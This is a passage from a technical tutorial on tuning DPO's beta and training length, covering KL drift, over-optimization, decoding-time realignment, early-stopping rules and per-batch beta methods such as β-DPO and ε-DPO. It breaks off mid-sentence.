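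Changing beta could move the model along a fixed curve of quality against KL, or it could shift the curve, so that quality is higher or lower at the same KL.

Gao and colleagues tested this for reinforcement learning by running PPO with several weights on the KL penalty, using a trained model and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL, a heavier penalty raised the proxy reward model's score but did not measurably raise the gold score. It affected the gold score much as stopping the run earlier did. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings, and they set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments.

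For DPO, it is less settled whether KL predicts quality regardless of beta. When Rafailov and colleagues added four intermediate checkpoints per run to their plots, the same type of formula still fit the points. This suggests that a model's KL predicts its quality better than the beta used to train it. But beta also determines how much weight DPO gives to pairs the model has already learned, so two runs with different betas could learn different things and still reach the same KL.

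A sweep can test whether beta affects quality apart from its effect on drift if two of its models have nearly the same KL from the reference model but different betas or training lengths. If their quality is also the same, beta mainly sets the distance from the reference model, and a lower learning rate or fewer steps might have the same effect. If one is clearly better, the user has a reason other than drift to prefer its beta.

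Comparing KL across training methods takes more care, because some changes to a model increase the KL without affecting the reward, and methods differ in how much they make such changes. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Best-of-n with n = 1,000 has a KL of only about 6 nats. When comparing DPO with IPO, for instance, the height of each curve's peak is more informative than the KL at which it occurs.

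### How much divergence the data can support

More preference data should allow a model to move further before it over-optimizes, because the learned preferences are more accurate. Aouad and colleagues derived how much further in September 2026. In their model, the gain in true reward from M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

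The two terms in the minimum come from two limits on picking a good response from a set of random ones. The best of n draws from a normal distribution lies about σ√(2 log n) above the average. The first limit is the KL budget, since K nats allow roughly as much selection as picking the best of e^K responses. The second is the amount of data, since M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the labels contain no information about any others.

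The divergence budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Ten times as many comparisons add only 2.3 nats to it. For the 92,000 pairs in the Reddit experiments, the budget is about 12 nats if every response is relevant to every prompt, and about 7.5 nats if one in a hundred is. A larger data set is a reason to try somewhat smaller betas, but not drastically smaller ones.

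Aouad and colleagues tested how the amount of data affects the results, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true rewards. They trained proxy reward models on M of its comparisons, with M from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the highest true reward that each proxy could reach through best-of-n sampling, with n up to 8,192. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0 percent for log M and 80 percent for √M. This confirms that returns diminish sharply, but the two logarithmic fits are too close to tell which form is right. With larger proxies and noise-free labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better.

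These experiments measured the best attainable reward and did not test whether the best KL budget equals log(pM). The absolute numbers probably don't apply to DPO. UltraFeedback has about 64,000 pairs, which gives a limit of about 12 nats, but the better of Kruzhilov's two UltraFeedback runs ended at roughly 83 nats for a 300-token response. Much of the KL in DPO presumably comes from changes that have little to do with the reward. The dependence on data size can still help adjust a KL target from an earlier sweep, but the target itself has to be measured.

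With very little preference data, DPO may not improve quality at any beta. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models of every size predicted preferences barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

### The best beta for three small chat models

The seven-beta sweep used summaries, which are short, so it provides little evidence about general chat. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) varied beta for two 7-billion-parameter models and one 1.5-billion-parameter model, all trained on UltraFeedback for up to three epochs. The table gives their length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. "Degenerate" marks models whose output broke down.

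| β | Mistral-7B | Tulu-2-7B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 | 4.82 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 4.75 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 5.00 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 5.89 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 4.91 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate | 5.52 |
| 0.001 | not tested | not tested | degenerate |

The best values, 0.01 and 0.02, are five to ten times smaller than the 0.1 in the original recipes for Zephyr and Tulu 2, which started from the same two 7-billion-parameter models. In Mahadik and colleagues' larger experiments in 2026, 0.01 also gave the best average at every model size. But quality can drop sharply just below the best beta. Halving beta from 0.02 to 0.01 left Tulu-2 worse than before DPO, and halving it again ruined the model.

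Many of the smaller differences in the table may be noise. The benchmark has 804 prompts, so a win rate of 16 percent has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the whole range of the Qwen2 results could be due to chance. Training length also varied, because Liu, Liu and Cohan kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss from each run. They did not measure the KL, so the table can't show whether the three models reached their best scores at similar divergences.

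For Mistral-7B, the probability of the token that ends a response fell more than that of any other common token, and it fell further at smaller betas. Smaller betas therefore generally led to longer responses. At β = 0.01, the average length was 359, compared with 205 before DPO. For a few tokens, the average log-probability fell by as much as 10 nats, a factor of 22,000. Single tokens can change this much even when the KL over whole responses is moderate, which may be why output can collapse so suddenly.

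The collapse was not visible in ranking accuracy. At β = 0.005, the broken Tulu-2 model still assigned the higher implicit reward to the chosen response in 75 percent of validation pairs, about the same as at the better betas. It gave the chosen response the higher probability in 68 percent of pairs, the highest share in its sweep.

The best beta also depends on the reference. When Liu, Liu and Cohan trained Mistral-7B with a stronger related model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, as the reference, the best beta rose to 1.0 and the win rate to 20.25. Staying close to the reference makes more sense when it is better than the model being trained. A beta from a published recipe is therefore a useful starting point only for runs with a similar reference.

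### Approximating the sweep with one trained model

Training five or more models is expensive. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, proposed a cheaper method that needs only one trained model and its reference. It follows from the formula for the exact optimum that Rafailov and colleagues used to derive DPO. There, the log-ratio of a response equals r/β minus a term that depends only on the prompt. Multiplying the log-ratio by a number λ gives λr/β, which is the value for a beta of β/λ. The optimum at the new beta is therefore

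$$\pi^*_{\beta/\lambda}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi^*_{\beta}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

In the earlier color example, the reference gives "blue" a probability of 0.5, and the optimum at β = 1 gives it 0.73. With λ = 2, "blue" gets a weight of 0.5 × (0.73/0.5)² ≈ 1.07, and the other two colors get about 0.07 each. Dividing by the sum gives "blue" a probability of 0.88, which is exactly the optimum at β = 0.5.

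The normalizer is again impossible to compute for a language model, so the method applies the formula to one token at a time. At each position, both models produce logits, the raw scores that the softmax function turns into token probabilities. With h_θ for the trained model's logits and h_ref for the reference's, the next token comes from

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(\lambda h_\theta + (1-\lambda)h_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

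The interpolated model is the reference model at λ = 0 and the trained model at λ = 1. Values in between approximate models trained with a larger beta, and values above 1 approximate models trained with a smaller one. These are approximations because the exact formula also accounts for how good the possible continuations of each token are at the new beta.

To run a sweep, the user samples responses at several values of λ, measures the KL and quality of each set, and plots them as before. Under the exact formula, the KL always rises with λ, so a single training run can provide as many points on the curve as the user wants. Sampling takes twice the time and memory because both models must process every token. Liu, Guo and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to find promising betas and then retraining only at those.

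The method was checked against retrained models on Reddit summarization, with PaLM 2 judging summaries of 1,000 test posts. The main experiment used a T5-Large model trained by reinforcement learning at β = 0.1. The mixed models had a higher win rate with a smaller beta, and so did the retrained models. For a DPO version, trained for 20,000 steps with 64 pairs per step, the mixed models instead did better with a beta above 0.1. In both cases, the mixed and retrained models performed similarly.

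The agreement was weaker when λ was above 1. Liu, Guo and colleagues also measured how often each model gave the human-preferred summary a higher average log-probability per token, and on this measure the gap between mixed and retrained models grew with λ. Zephyr's text began to lose coherence at λ = 10. It is safer to train the one model at a small beta and use λ below 1 to explore larger betas, as long as that model has not already broken down.

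The method also assumes that the trained model is the optimum for its beta. Real DPO runs often don't reach that optimum, for the same reasons that their divergence is hard to predict. If the model learned something wrong at β = 0.01, mixing in the reference weakens the mistake but cannot show whether a run at β = 0.1 would have avoided it. The best λ is a good estimate of how far to move in the direction the model has already taken, but a less certain estimate of the right beta for a new run, particularly with SGD.

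Some later work uses the same idea to adjust a model after deployment. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) trains one additional layer and mixes the logits with and without it, so the user can choose the strength of alignment for each request. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) also keeps both sets of logits available, which uses more memory and slows generation. *DeRaDiff* (2026) applies the method to image generators, whose betas range from 500 to 10,000 in its experiments.

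### What a win rate can miss

A sweep finds the best beta only by the quality measure it uses, and comparing chat responses may not reveal that a model has lost other abilities. Liu, Guo and colleagues found an example in Zephyr, which was released with β = 0.1. Mixing its logits with the reference model's suggested that β = 0.2 would do almost as well on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers to 160 questions from 1 to 10. When they retrained the model at 0.2, it scored 7.23, compared with 7.37 for the original.

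Before DPO, the model solved 36.5 percent of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. After DPO, it solved 12.7 percent at β = 0.1 and 30.0 percent at β = 0.2. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it scored higher at β = 0.1, with 57.5 percent compared with 54.7 percent at β = 0.2. A user who looked only at MT-Bench would have chosen β = 0.1 and lost about two-thirds of the model's accuracy on GSM8K.

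Judges also have biases. Liu, Liu and Cohan note that language models used as judges are often inconsistent and favor their own outputs. In their experiments, GPT-4 both scored the training responses and judged the results. If it made the same mistake in both steps, a model that learned the mistake would be judged better, so this kind of win rate can keep rising after people would have noticed a decline. AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length bias but not for other biases.

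The narrower a judge's criterion, the more easily a model can satisfy it without improving the response. In another experiment by Liu, Guo and colleagues, a model had to rewrite a list of arguments as natural prose without adding new content. At λ = 5, it copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray characters. A judge that checks only for invented arguments might pass this response, because it contains none.

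When a task's results can be checked, measuring them directly avoids most of these problems. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) evaluated 16 combinations of beta, learning rate and training steps on tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks in areas such as airlines and retail. The sign of the chosen responses' implicit reward predicted the best checkpoint better than the margin or accuracy did. A negative value meant the model had become less likely than the reference to take a correct action.

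That finding seems to conflict with the Reddit experiments, in which chosen responses had to become less likely for the win rate to improve. The tasks probably explain the difference. A post has many good summaries, so a model can move probability from one to another without harm, but an agent often has only one correct next action, and any probability that action loses goes to wrong ones.

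## Deciding how long to train

At a fixed beta, training length also controls how far a model drifts from the reference. A beta sweep usually compares models at the end of training, but an earlier checkpoint that has drifted less may write better responses than the final one.

### Drift and quality within one epoch

In their 2024 experiments on Reddit summaries, Rafailov and colleagues measured KL and win rate at four evenly spaced points within each run. The KL rose almost without interruption, but most runs with small betas had their highest win rate after about a quarter of the epoch and then got worse.

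A quarter of that epoch is about 180 updates, or 23,000 preference pairs. The learning rate rose linearly over the first 150 updates, so these runs reached their best measured score after only 30 updates at the full rate. If the rate then stayed constant, the updates up to that point account for about 16 percent of the learning rate summed over the whole run. The true peak could be somewhat earlier or later, because each run had few checkpoints and 256 prompts give a noisy win rate.

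A fixed beta doesn't stop this drift. The sigmoid factor shrinks the gradient as the margins grow, but RMSprop, like Adam, cancels most of the shrinkage that all pairs share, so the model keeps moving at a rate set mainly by the learning rate.

### Why a checkpoint differs from a short run

It is tempting to read this result as advice to train for a quarter of an epoch. Whether that would give the same model depends on the learning-rate schedule. Many recipes lower the learning rate to zero along a cosine curve, where T is the planned number of updates:

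$$\eta(t)=\frac{\eta_{\max}}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

A quarter of the way through a run of T updates, the learning rate is still at 85 percent of its maximum, whereas it would have reached zero by then in a run planned for T/4 updates.

With Adam, the sum of the learning rates is a rough measure of how far training can move the model. For the checkpoint at T/4 it is

$$\int_0^{T/4}\eta(t)\,dt=\frac{\eta_{\max}}{2}\left(\frac{T}{4}+\frac{T}{\pi}\sin\frac{\pi}{4}\right)\approx 0.24\,\eta_{\max}T$$

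In a complete run of T/4 updates, the learning rates sum to 0.125 η_max T, so the checkpoint taken after T/4 updates of the longer run has had about 1.9 times as much training by this measure. A short run would need about 0.475T updates to match it. The two models would still differ, because large updates leave the weights fluctuating from batch to batch, and the small updates at the end of a schedule average out much of that noise.

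Rafailov and colleagues describe a learning-rate warm-up but mention no decay. If there was none, stopping after 180 updates would have produced the same model as their checkpoint at that step. The 25 percent figure doesn't apply to runs with a cosine schedule.

### Two betas and three training lengths

Huang and colleagues varied beta and training length when they tested χPO, their version of DPO with a stronger penalty on large probability ratios. They trained Pythia-1B on 92,900 pairs of Reddit summaries with AdamW, batches of 64, a learning rate of 1e-6 and a cosine schedule. GPT-4o compared the models' summaries of 512 posts with those in the data set. The table gives the final checkpoints' win rates in percent, with standard errors over three seeds.

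| β | Epochs | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8 ± 2.1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3 ± 0.8 | 56.1 ± 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0 ± 0.7 | 48.0 ± 1.6 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7 ± 3.9 | 50.6 ± 1.6 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4 ± 1.5 | 52.8 ± 2.3 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 51.6 ± 0.8 |

Huang and colleagues treat one epoch at β = 0.05 as the standard setup for DPO. Compared with that setup, training for four epochs loses 17.8 points, dividing beta by ten loses 41.1, and doing both loses 55.3. Depending on which change comes first, beta accounts for 37.5 to 41.1 points of the combined drop and the extra epochs for 14.2 to 17.8. Roughly 70 percent of the drop therefore comes from the tenfold cut in beta and 30 percent from the fourfold increase in epochs.

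At β = 0.005, percentage points understate the damage from extra epochs because a win rate of 14.7 percent can't fall much further. Going from one epoch to four cut the odds of winning by a factor of about 30. At β = 0.05, the same change halved the odds, from 1.26 to 0.61. A small beta therefore leaves much less room for error in choosing how long to train.

χPO lost 8.5 points over four epochs at β = 0.05 and showed no clear trend at 0.005. Its best result was no better than DPO's within the error bars, so its advantage was that it worked over a wider range of settings. The comparison also favors χPO somewhat. Huang and colleagues tuned two extra parameters for it that DPO doesn't have, and at β = 0.05 they chose different values for different numbers of epochs. The same beta also doesn't mean the same strength of constraint in the two losses.

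A separate two-epoch comparison measured the win rate every 250 updates. DPO peaked after about half an epoch, with large differences between seeds, and then declined. χPO kept improving until it leveled off during the second epoch, and its KL stayed much lower than DPO's.

If the cosine schedule covered both epochs, the early DPO peak is compatible with the table, where DPO did best with one full epoch, and doesn't show that one epoch is too long. The total learning rate up to the peak would be nearly the same as over a complete one-epoch run (0.475 against 0.5, in units of one epoch at the maximum rate).

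### Why Zephyr could train for three epochs

*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the chat model of the same name, seems to contradict these results. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback. After one epoch of DPO it ranked every training pair correctly, which they took as a sign of strong overfitting. Yet they found that this did not hurt performance on MT-Bench or AlpacaEval, and their best model had one epoch of supervised fine-tuning followed by three epochs of DPO.

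A model can reach perfect training accuracy by memorizing the labels on its training pairs and still write good responses of its own. Huang and colleagues distinguish such overfitting from over-optimization. We still need to explain why three epochs helped Zephyr when a second epoch already hurt Pythia.

Model size is one likely reason. In the experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, the 1-billion-parameter model was much more prone to over-optimization than the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Larger models have also gained from long training on other tasks. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) trained two 14-billion-parameter models on forecasting, using preferences based on how the predicted events turned out. At β = 0.1, accuracy leveled off only in the fifth epoch for Phi-4 and in the fourth for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

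*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) used DPO on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and the best checkpoint by validation loss generally came after the first epoch. In one setting at β = 0.05, even the 70-billion-parameter model ended its responses by counting (1, 2, 3 and so on) or repeating itself. Preventing this required raising β to 0.2. The learning rate was 2e-5, forty times the 5e-7 in many other recipes, so an epoch in this project could move a model much further than an epoch elsewhere.

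The data and the judge may matter as much as size. GPT-4 supplied the UltraFeedback scores and also judged both of Zephyr's benchmarks, so a model that overfit to GPT-4's preferences could still score highly. The Reddit summaries, by contrast, were labeled by people. AlpacaEval also had no correction for length in 2023, and DPO tends to make responses longer, which may have raised Zephyr's score.

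Chat benchmarks also didn't show Zephyr's loss of math accuracy. Liu, Guo and colleagues measured that loss but didn't test the model after one epoch of DPO, so it isn't clear how much of the loss came from the later epochs. The Zephyr and Pythia experiments differ in model size, data, judge and beta, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most.

How long to train with DPO also depends on the starting model. Tunstall and colleagues found that longer DPO training lowered performance if supervised fine-tuning had lasted more than one epoch. Changing the supervised stage is therefore a reason to recheck the length of the DPO stage.

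### Preference margins and lost abilities

*Capability Traps in DPO*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, warns against using the preference margin to decide when to stop training. Its findings closely match those in Pollanen's *The Viscosity of Logic*, which appears to be an earlier version. Pollanen trained Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B at 13 betas from 0.0005 to 0.1, each for 200 updates with a batch size of 4, and tested them on 14 short probes covering logic, arithmetic, formatting, negation and resistance to false claims.

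For LLaMA-2, the final preference margin had a correlation of −0.91 with the logic score, so models with larger margins tended to be worse at logic. For Mistral, the margin's correlation was +0.27 with logic, −0.70 with formatting and −0.64 with negation, while arithmetic scores hardly changed. A larger margin can therefore accompany a loss of ability, but the ability affected depends on the model.

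These correlations compare finished models with different betas, so they don't directly test the margin as a stopping signal within one run. Pollanen's margins may also already be multiplied by beta, like the ones that trainers log. If so, dividing by beta would reverse the order of Mistral's margins, since 1.4 at β = 0.0005 corresponds to a Δ of 2,800 and 8.3 at β = 0.1 to a Δ of 83.

The logic score is also fragile because it averages only three probes. At β = 0.01, Mistral scored 2.38, −0.62 and −1.62 on them, for an average just above zero. Pollanen treats a positive average as a distinct good regime, but this average is positive only because of one probe.

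Another experiment tested whether the order of settings matters. With five seeds each, Mistral trained either for 200 updates at β = 0.01, or for 200 updates at β = 0.02 and then 200 more at β = 0.01. The average logic score was +0.29 on the first path and −0.12 on the second, and the formatting score was −0.76 on the first and −1.02 on the second. Pollanen concludes that training at high beta does damage that later training at a lower beta can't undo, and *Capability Traps in DPO* draws the same conclusion for math and formatting.

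However, the second path was also twice as long, so longer training alone could explain the decline. Pollanen reports no run of 400 updates at β = 0.01 for comparison. With AdamW, the optimizer in these runs, a higher beta usually reduces drift, although Pollanen describes it as stronger pressure on the model. The result is a good reason to retest a model's abilities after changing beta partway through a run, but it is weak evidence that the order caused the decline.

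### Signals for early stopping

Validation loss is a common way to choose a checkpoint, and the Llama project above used it. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) compares validation loss with win rate during DPO training. Higher losses coincided with better win rates, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss was not the best one.

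Huang and colleagues monitored the win rate every 250 updates during training, so the paper overstates the difficulty when it also rules out early stopping by win rate on the grounds that nobody can monitor it. Each measurement requires new responses and a judge's verdict on each, which is practical for a handful of checkpoints but not for every update.

Signals that take less compute than a full evaluation can help determine when to run one. *Dynamics Aware Preference Optimization for Vision Language Models* (2026) tracks changes in the log-probabilities of held-out responses as a signal for early stopping, which requires no sampling. Such a signal can show that a model is changing quickly, but not whether its new responses are better.

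An average score can also hide a sharp drop on one kind of task. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* tested 16 DPO configurations. One improved the agent on airline, retail and banking tasks. Another reduced its banking score to 0.01, and a third removed much of its existing ability on airline and retail tasks. An agent that handles several kinds of task needs a separate minimum score for each.

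### A worked stopping rule

Suppose a user plans a run of 1,000 updates with a cosine schedule and sets aside 1,000 prompts for evaluation. A judge compares each response with one from the reference model, so the win rate starts at 50 percent. The reference model solves 40 percent of a set of math problems, and the user decides in advance not to accept less than 35 percent. The hypothetical results are:

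| Update | Reverse KL (nats per response) | Win rate | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 40% |
| 125 | 6 | 56.0% | 40% |
| 250 | 14 | 60.5% | 39% |
| 375 | 24 | 61.0% | 38% |
| 500 | 35 | 59.0% | 37% |
| 625 | 47 | 56.5% | 36% |

The user applies the following rule.

1. Stop if math accuracy falls below the minimum, or if the KL has risen and the win rate is more than two standard errors below its best value so far.
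2. Among the checkpoints that meet the minimum, keep the one with the lowest KL whose win rate is within one standard error of the best.
3. Train a new model with a complete schedule that should end near the same KL, and compare it with the saved checkpoint on new prompts.

All checkpoints answer the same prompts, so the relevant standard error is for the difference in win rate between two checkpoints. If the judge's verdict changes on 20 percent of the 1,000 prompts, that standard error is about √(0.2/1000), or 1.4 percentage points. At update 500, the win rate is 2 points below the best, which could be noise, so training continues. At update 625, it is 4.5 points below, more than three standard errors, so training stops.

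The highest win rate came at update 375, but update 250 is only half a point lower and has a KL of 14 nats instead of 24. The rule therefore selects update 250, whose smaller divergence gives a larger safety margin against flaws that the judge doesn't notice.

Update 250 is a quarter of the way through the schedule, so a complete cosine run with the same total learning rate would take about 475 updates. The user restarts from the reference model, trains for that many updates, and measures the KL at the end. The conversion is only approximate, so the length needs adjusting if the KL is far from 14 nats. The new prompts matter because the best of several noisy scores is partly due to luck. If the new model does no better on them than the checkpoint from update 250, the user can keep the checkpoint.

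With a small beta, quality may peak within the first quarter of an epoch, so the first evaluations should come earlier than in this example. If the win rate is still rising at the last update, the run was too short or beta was too high. If both the KL and the win rate have barely moved, the learning rate is the first thing to check.

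## Adjusting beta by batch or by preference pair

The runs described so far used one beta for every preference pair. But a data set may contain both pairs of nearly equal answers and pairs where one answer is plainly bad, and a beta that suits one kind can harm training on the other. Since 2024, several methods have varied beta within a run, by batch or by pair, though they differ in which pairs get the larger beta.

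### How the best beta depends on the pairs

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, trained Pythia models on two versions of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The "low gap" version uses the original pairs, whose two responses tend to be similar. The "high gap" version replaces each rejected response with the output of a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B model. They trained each model for one epoch, then used GPT-4 to compare its responses with the chosen responses in the test set. The table gives the win rates of Pythia-1.4B in percent, as listed in *ξ-DPO*.

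| Training pairs | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low gap | 43 | 37 | 33 |
| High gap | 7 | 28 | 31 |

Wu and colleagues report that raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate on the low-gap pairs from 42 to 33 percent. On the high-gap pairs, the same change raised the win rate from near zero to about the same level. The similar results at β = 0.5 are what one would expect if both models stayed close to the reference.

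Wu and colleagues attribute the failure at β = 0.1 to overfitting. A model can easily learn to tell another model's output from the original chosen responses, so nearly all high-gap pairs push it in the same direction. The loss then keeps falling as the margins grow, much as it does with unanimous labels. At β = 0.5, the shrinking sigmoid factor slows this growth when the margin is a fifth as large as it would need to be at β = 0.1.

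However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the quality gap. All the high-gap rejected responses came from one language model, probably one that writes much like the model being trained. Lowering the probability of these responses may damage the trained model's ordinary output in a way that lowering the probability of badly written human answers would not. The best beta for either data set could also be outside the range from 0.1 to 0.5.

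### The β-DPO algorithm

Wu and colleagues' method raises beta for batches with large margins and lowers it for batches with small ones. It calculates the margins from the model being trained, so it needs no extra reward model or forward passes. Each update has five steps.

1. For every pair in a batch of 64, compute the implicit reward margin at a fixed base value β₀, usually 0.1. This gives M_i = β₀Δ_i.
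2. Update a running mean M₀ and a running standard deviation s of these margins. The old estimate gets a weight of 0.9 and the new batch a weight of 0.1.
3. Draw 80 percent of the pairs without replacement. The chance of drawing a pair follows a normal curve with mean M₀ and standard deviation s, so pairs with unusual margins rarely remain.
4. Compute the batch's beta from its average margin, where α sets the strength of the adjustment:

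$$\beta_{\mathrm{batch}} = \beta_0\,\big[1+\alpha(\bar M - M_0)\big]$$

5. Compute the ordinary DPO loss on the remaining pairs with this beta, and update the model.

Suppose α = 0.6, the running mean M₀ is 1.0, the running standard deviation s is 1.5, and a new batch has margins with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 2.5. The running mean becomes 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 1.1, and the running standard deviation becomes 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 1.6. The filter keeps 51 of the 64 pairs. Relative to a pair at the running mean, a pair with a margin of 3 has a sampling weight of 0.49, and one with a margin of 6 has a weight of 0.009. The batch's beta is 0.1 × [1 + 0.6 × (1.6 − 1.1)] = 0.13 if the kept pairs have an average margin of 1.6, and 0.07 if their average is 0.6.

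Random batches usually differ less than this. With a standard deviation of 1.6, the average of 51 pairs typically lies within about 0.22 of the mean, and a deviation of 0.22 changes beta by only 13 percent. In the sweeps described earlier, even halving beta often changed the win rate by only a point or two.

The rule also can't determine the right overall level of beta. M₀ follows the average margin of the training data, so beta stays near β₀ whether the data is mostly high-gap or low-gap. A user with mostly high-gap pairs still has to raise β₀ by hand.

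### What the filter and the batch rule contribute

Wu and colleagues tested the two parts of the method separately. The table shows win rates in percent on the original Anthropic comparisons.

| Method | Pythia-410M | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 26.2 | 51.5 |
| Batch-level beta only | 27.2 | 55.2 |
| Filtering only | 29.0 | 53.4 |
| Both (β-DPO) | 30.2 | 57.1 |

Filtering accounts for most of the gain in the small model. The batch rule accounts for more of the gain in the large one. For Pythia-1.4B, adjusting beta alone raised the win rate from 42.8 to 43.5 percent, and the full method raised it to 48.7. The paper's "improvements exceeding 10%" are relative changes, and the full method gained between 4 and 6 percentage points.

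These win rates have no error bars. In another of the paper's experiments, Wu and colleagues replaced the running mean M₀ with constants between 0 and 10, and the win rate varied between about 53 and 57 percent with no clear trend. The running mean gave 57.1 percent. A difference of a point or two between methods may therefore be chance.

The filter probably helps in part by removing wrong labels. Wu and colleagues compared filtering rules by sorting the pairs in each batch by gradient size and dropping 20 percent. Dropping the pairs with the largest gradients worked best. In DPO, a large gradient usually comes from a pair that the model ranks against its label, and Wu and colleagues suspect that many of these labels are flipped.

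### Why per-pair adjustment failed

The same formula can also set beta for a single pair, with M_i in place of the batch average. Wu and colleagues compared the batch and single-pair versions on mixtures of low-gap and high-gap data.

| Method | 10% high-gap pairs | 40% high-gap pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.2 | 29.2 |
| Per-pair beta | 49.2 | 16.8 |
| Batch-level beta | 57.7 | 34.9 |

With 40 percent high-gap pairs, the per-pair version scored 12 points lower than plain DPO, while the batch-level version scored 6 points higher. But the batch-level version's score fell by 23 points between the two mixtures. The data mattered much more than the adjustment, as expected, because the rule can't change beta's overall level. The comparison also omits the simplest alternative, DPO with a larger fixed beta for the mixture with more high-gap pairs.

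Wu and colleagues attribute the per-pair failure to outliers, whose extreme betas cause disproportionate updates. A more specific problem may be that beta can become negative, which reverses the update, so the model learns to prefer the rejected response. With α = 0.6, this happens for any pair whose margin is more than 1/0.6 = 1.67 below the mean. In the numerical example above, that would be about 15 percent of pairs if margins are normally distributed.

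Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, raises the same objection to the batch rule, where it matters less because batch averages vary much less than single pairs. The published formula sets no lower limit on beta, but an implementation may well add one, since the run with M₀ fixed at 10 would otherwise have had a negative beta for nearly every batch unless its margins were very large. With a floor just above zero, the hardest pairs would have almost no influence, rather than a reversed influence.

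Noisy implicit rewards don't fully explain why per-pair adjustment fails. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison using SimPO, a DPO variant without a reference model, with margins from two separately trained reward models. With the stronger reward model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 53.7 percent with a fixed beta, 54.9 percent with batch-level adjustment and 49.1 percent with per-pair adjustment.

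β-DPO's gains on newer models are smaller. In the original paper, it raised the length-corrected win rate by 2.9 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and by 2.6 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, though Mistral's raw win rate fell by about a point. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, reran the comparison on four models. Three members of the team had also worked on β-DPO, so this is not an independent replication. The gains were 1.4 points for Llama-3-8B, 0.8 for Mistral-7B, 0.2 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.1 for Qwen2.5-7B, with standard errors of 1.2 to 1.5 points on each score. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts, Qwen2.5 gained 6.7 points and Llama-3 gained 3.7, while the other two gained less than 1.

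### ε-DPO: testing a slightly different beta on each pair

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces ε-DPO, which chooses beta for each pair without using the margin directly. The method estimates how a model trained at a slightly lower or higher beta would rate the two responses, then picks the beta that seems to separate them better.

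The candidates are β/(1+ε) and β/(1−ε), with ε usually 0.01. Training a model at each candidate is out of the question, so ε-DPO uses the logit mixing described earlier, with λ = 1+ε for the lower beta and λ = 1−ε for the higher one. DPO already runs both models on both responses, so the mixing needs no further forward passes. For each candidate, the method computes

$$z = \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}$$

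which is the log of how much more likely the chosen response is than the rejected one. If z rises steadily as beta falls, the pair gets the lower beta. If z rises steadily as beta grows, the pair gets the higher beta. In any other case, beta stays as it is. After the update, the average beta over the batch becomes the starting value for the next batch.

Consider a chosen response of 300 tokens and a rejected response of 100, with β = 0.01. The trained model gives them log-probabilities of −290 and −104, and the reference gives them −292 and −100. The log-ratios are 2 and −4, so the margin Δ is 6. Suppose also that the next-token distributions of the two models differ by a KL of 0.05 nats at each position. Mixing the logits then gives approximately these log-probabilities:

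| Beta | Chosen | Rejected | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0099 (λ = 1.01) | −290.13 | −104.09 | −186.04 |
| 0.0100 (λ = 1) | −290.00 | −104.00 | −186.00 |
| 0.0101 (λ = 0.99) | −289.87 | −103.91 | −185.96 |

Here z rises with beta, so the pair gets β = 0.0101.

That result may seem odd, because the model has already learned to favor the chosen response relative to the reference. The reason lies in the normalization at each token. Raising λ by ε adds ε times the log-ratio to a response's log-probability, but renormalizing the probabilities at each position subtracts about ε times the KL at that position. For small ε, the test therefore depends on the sign of

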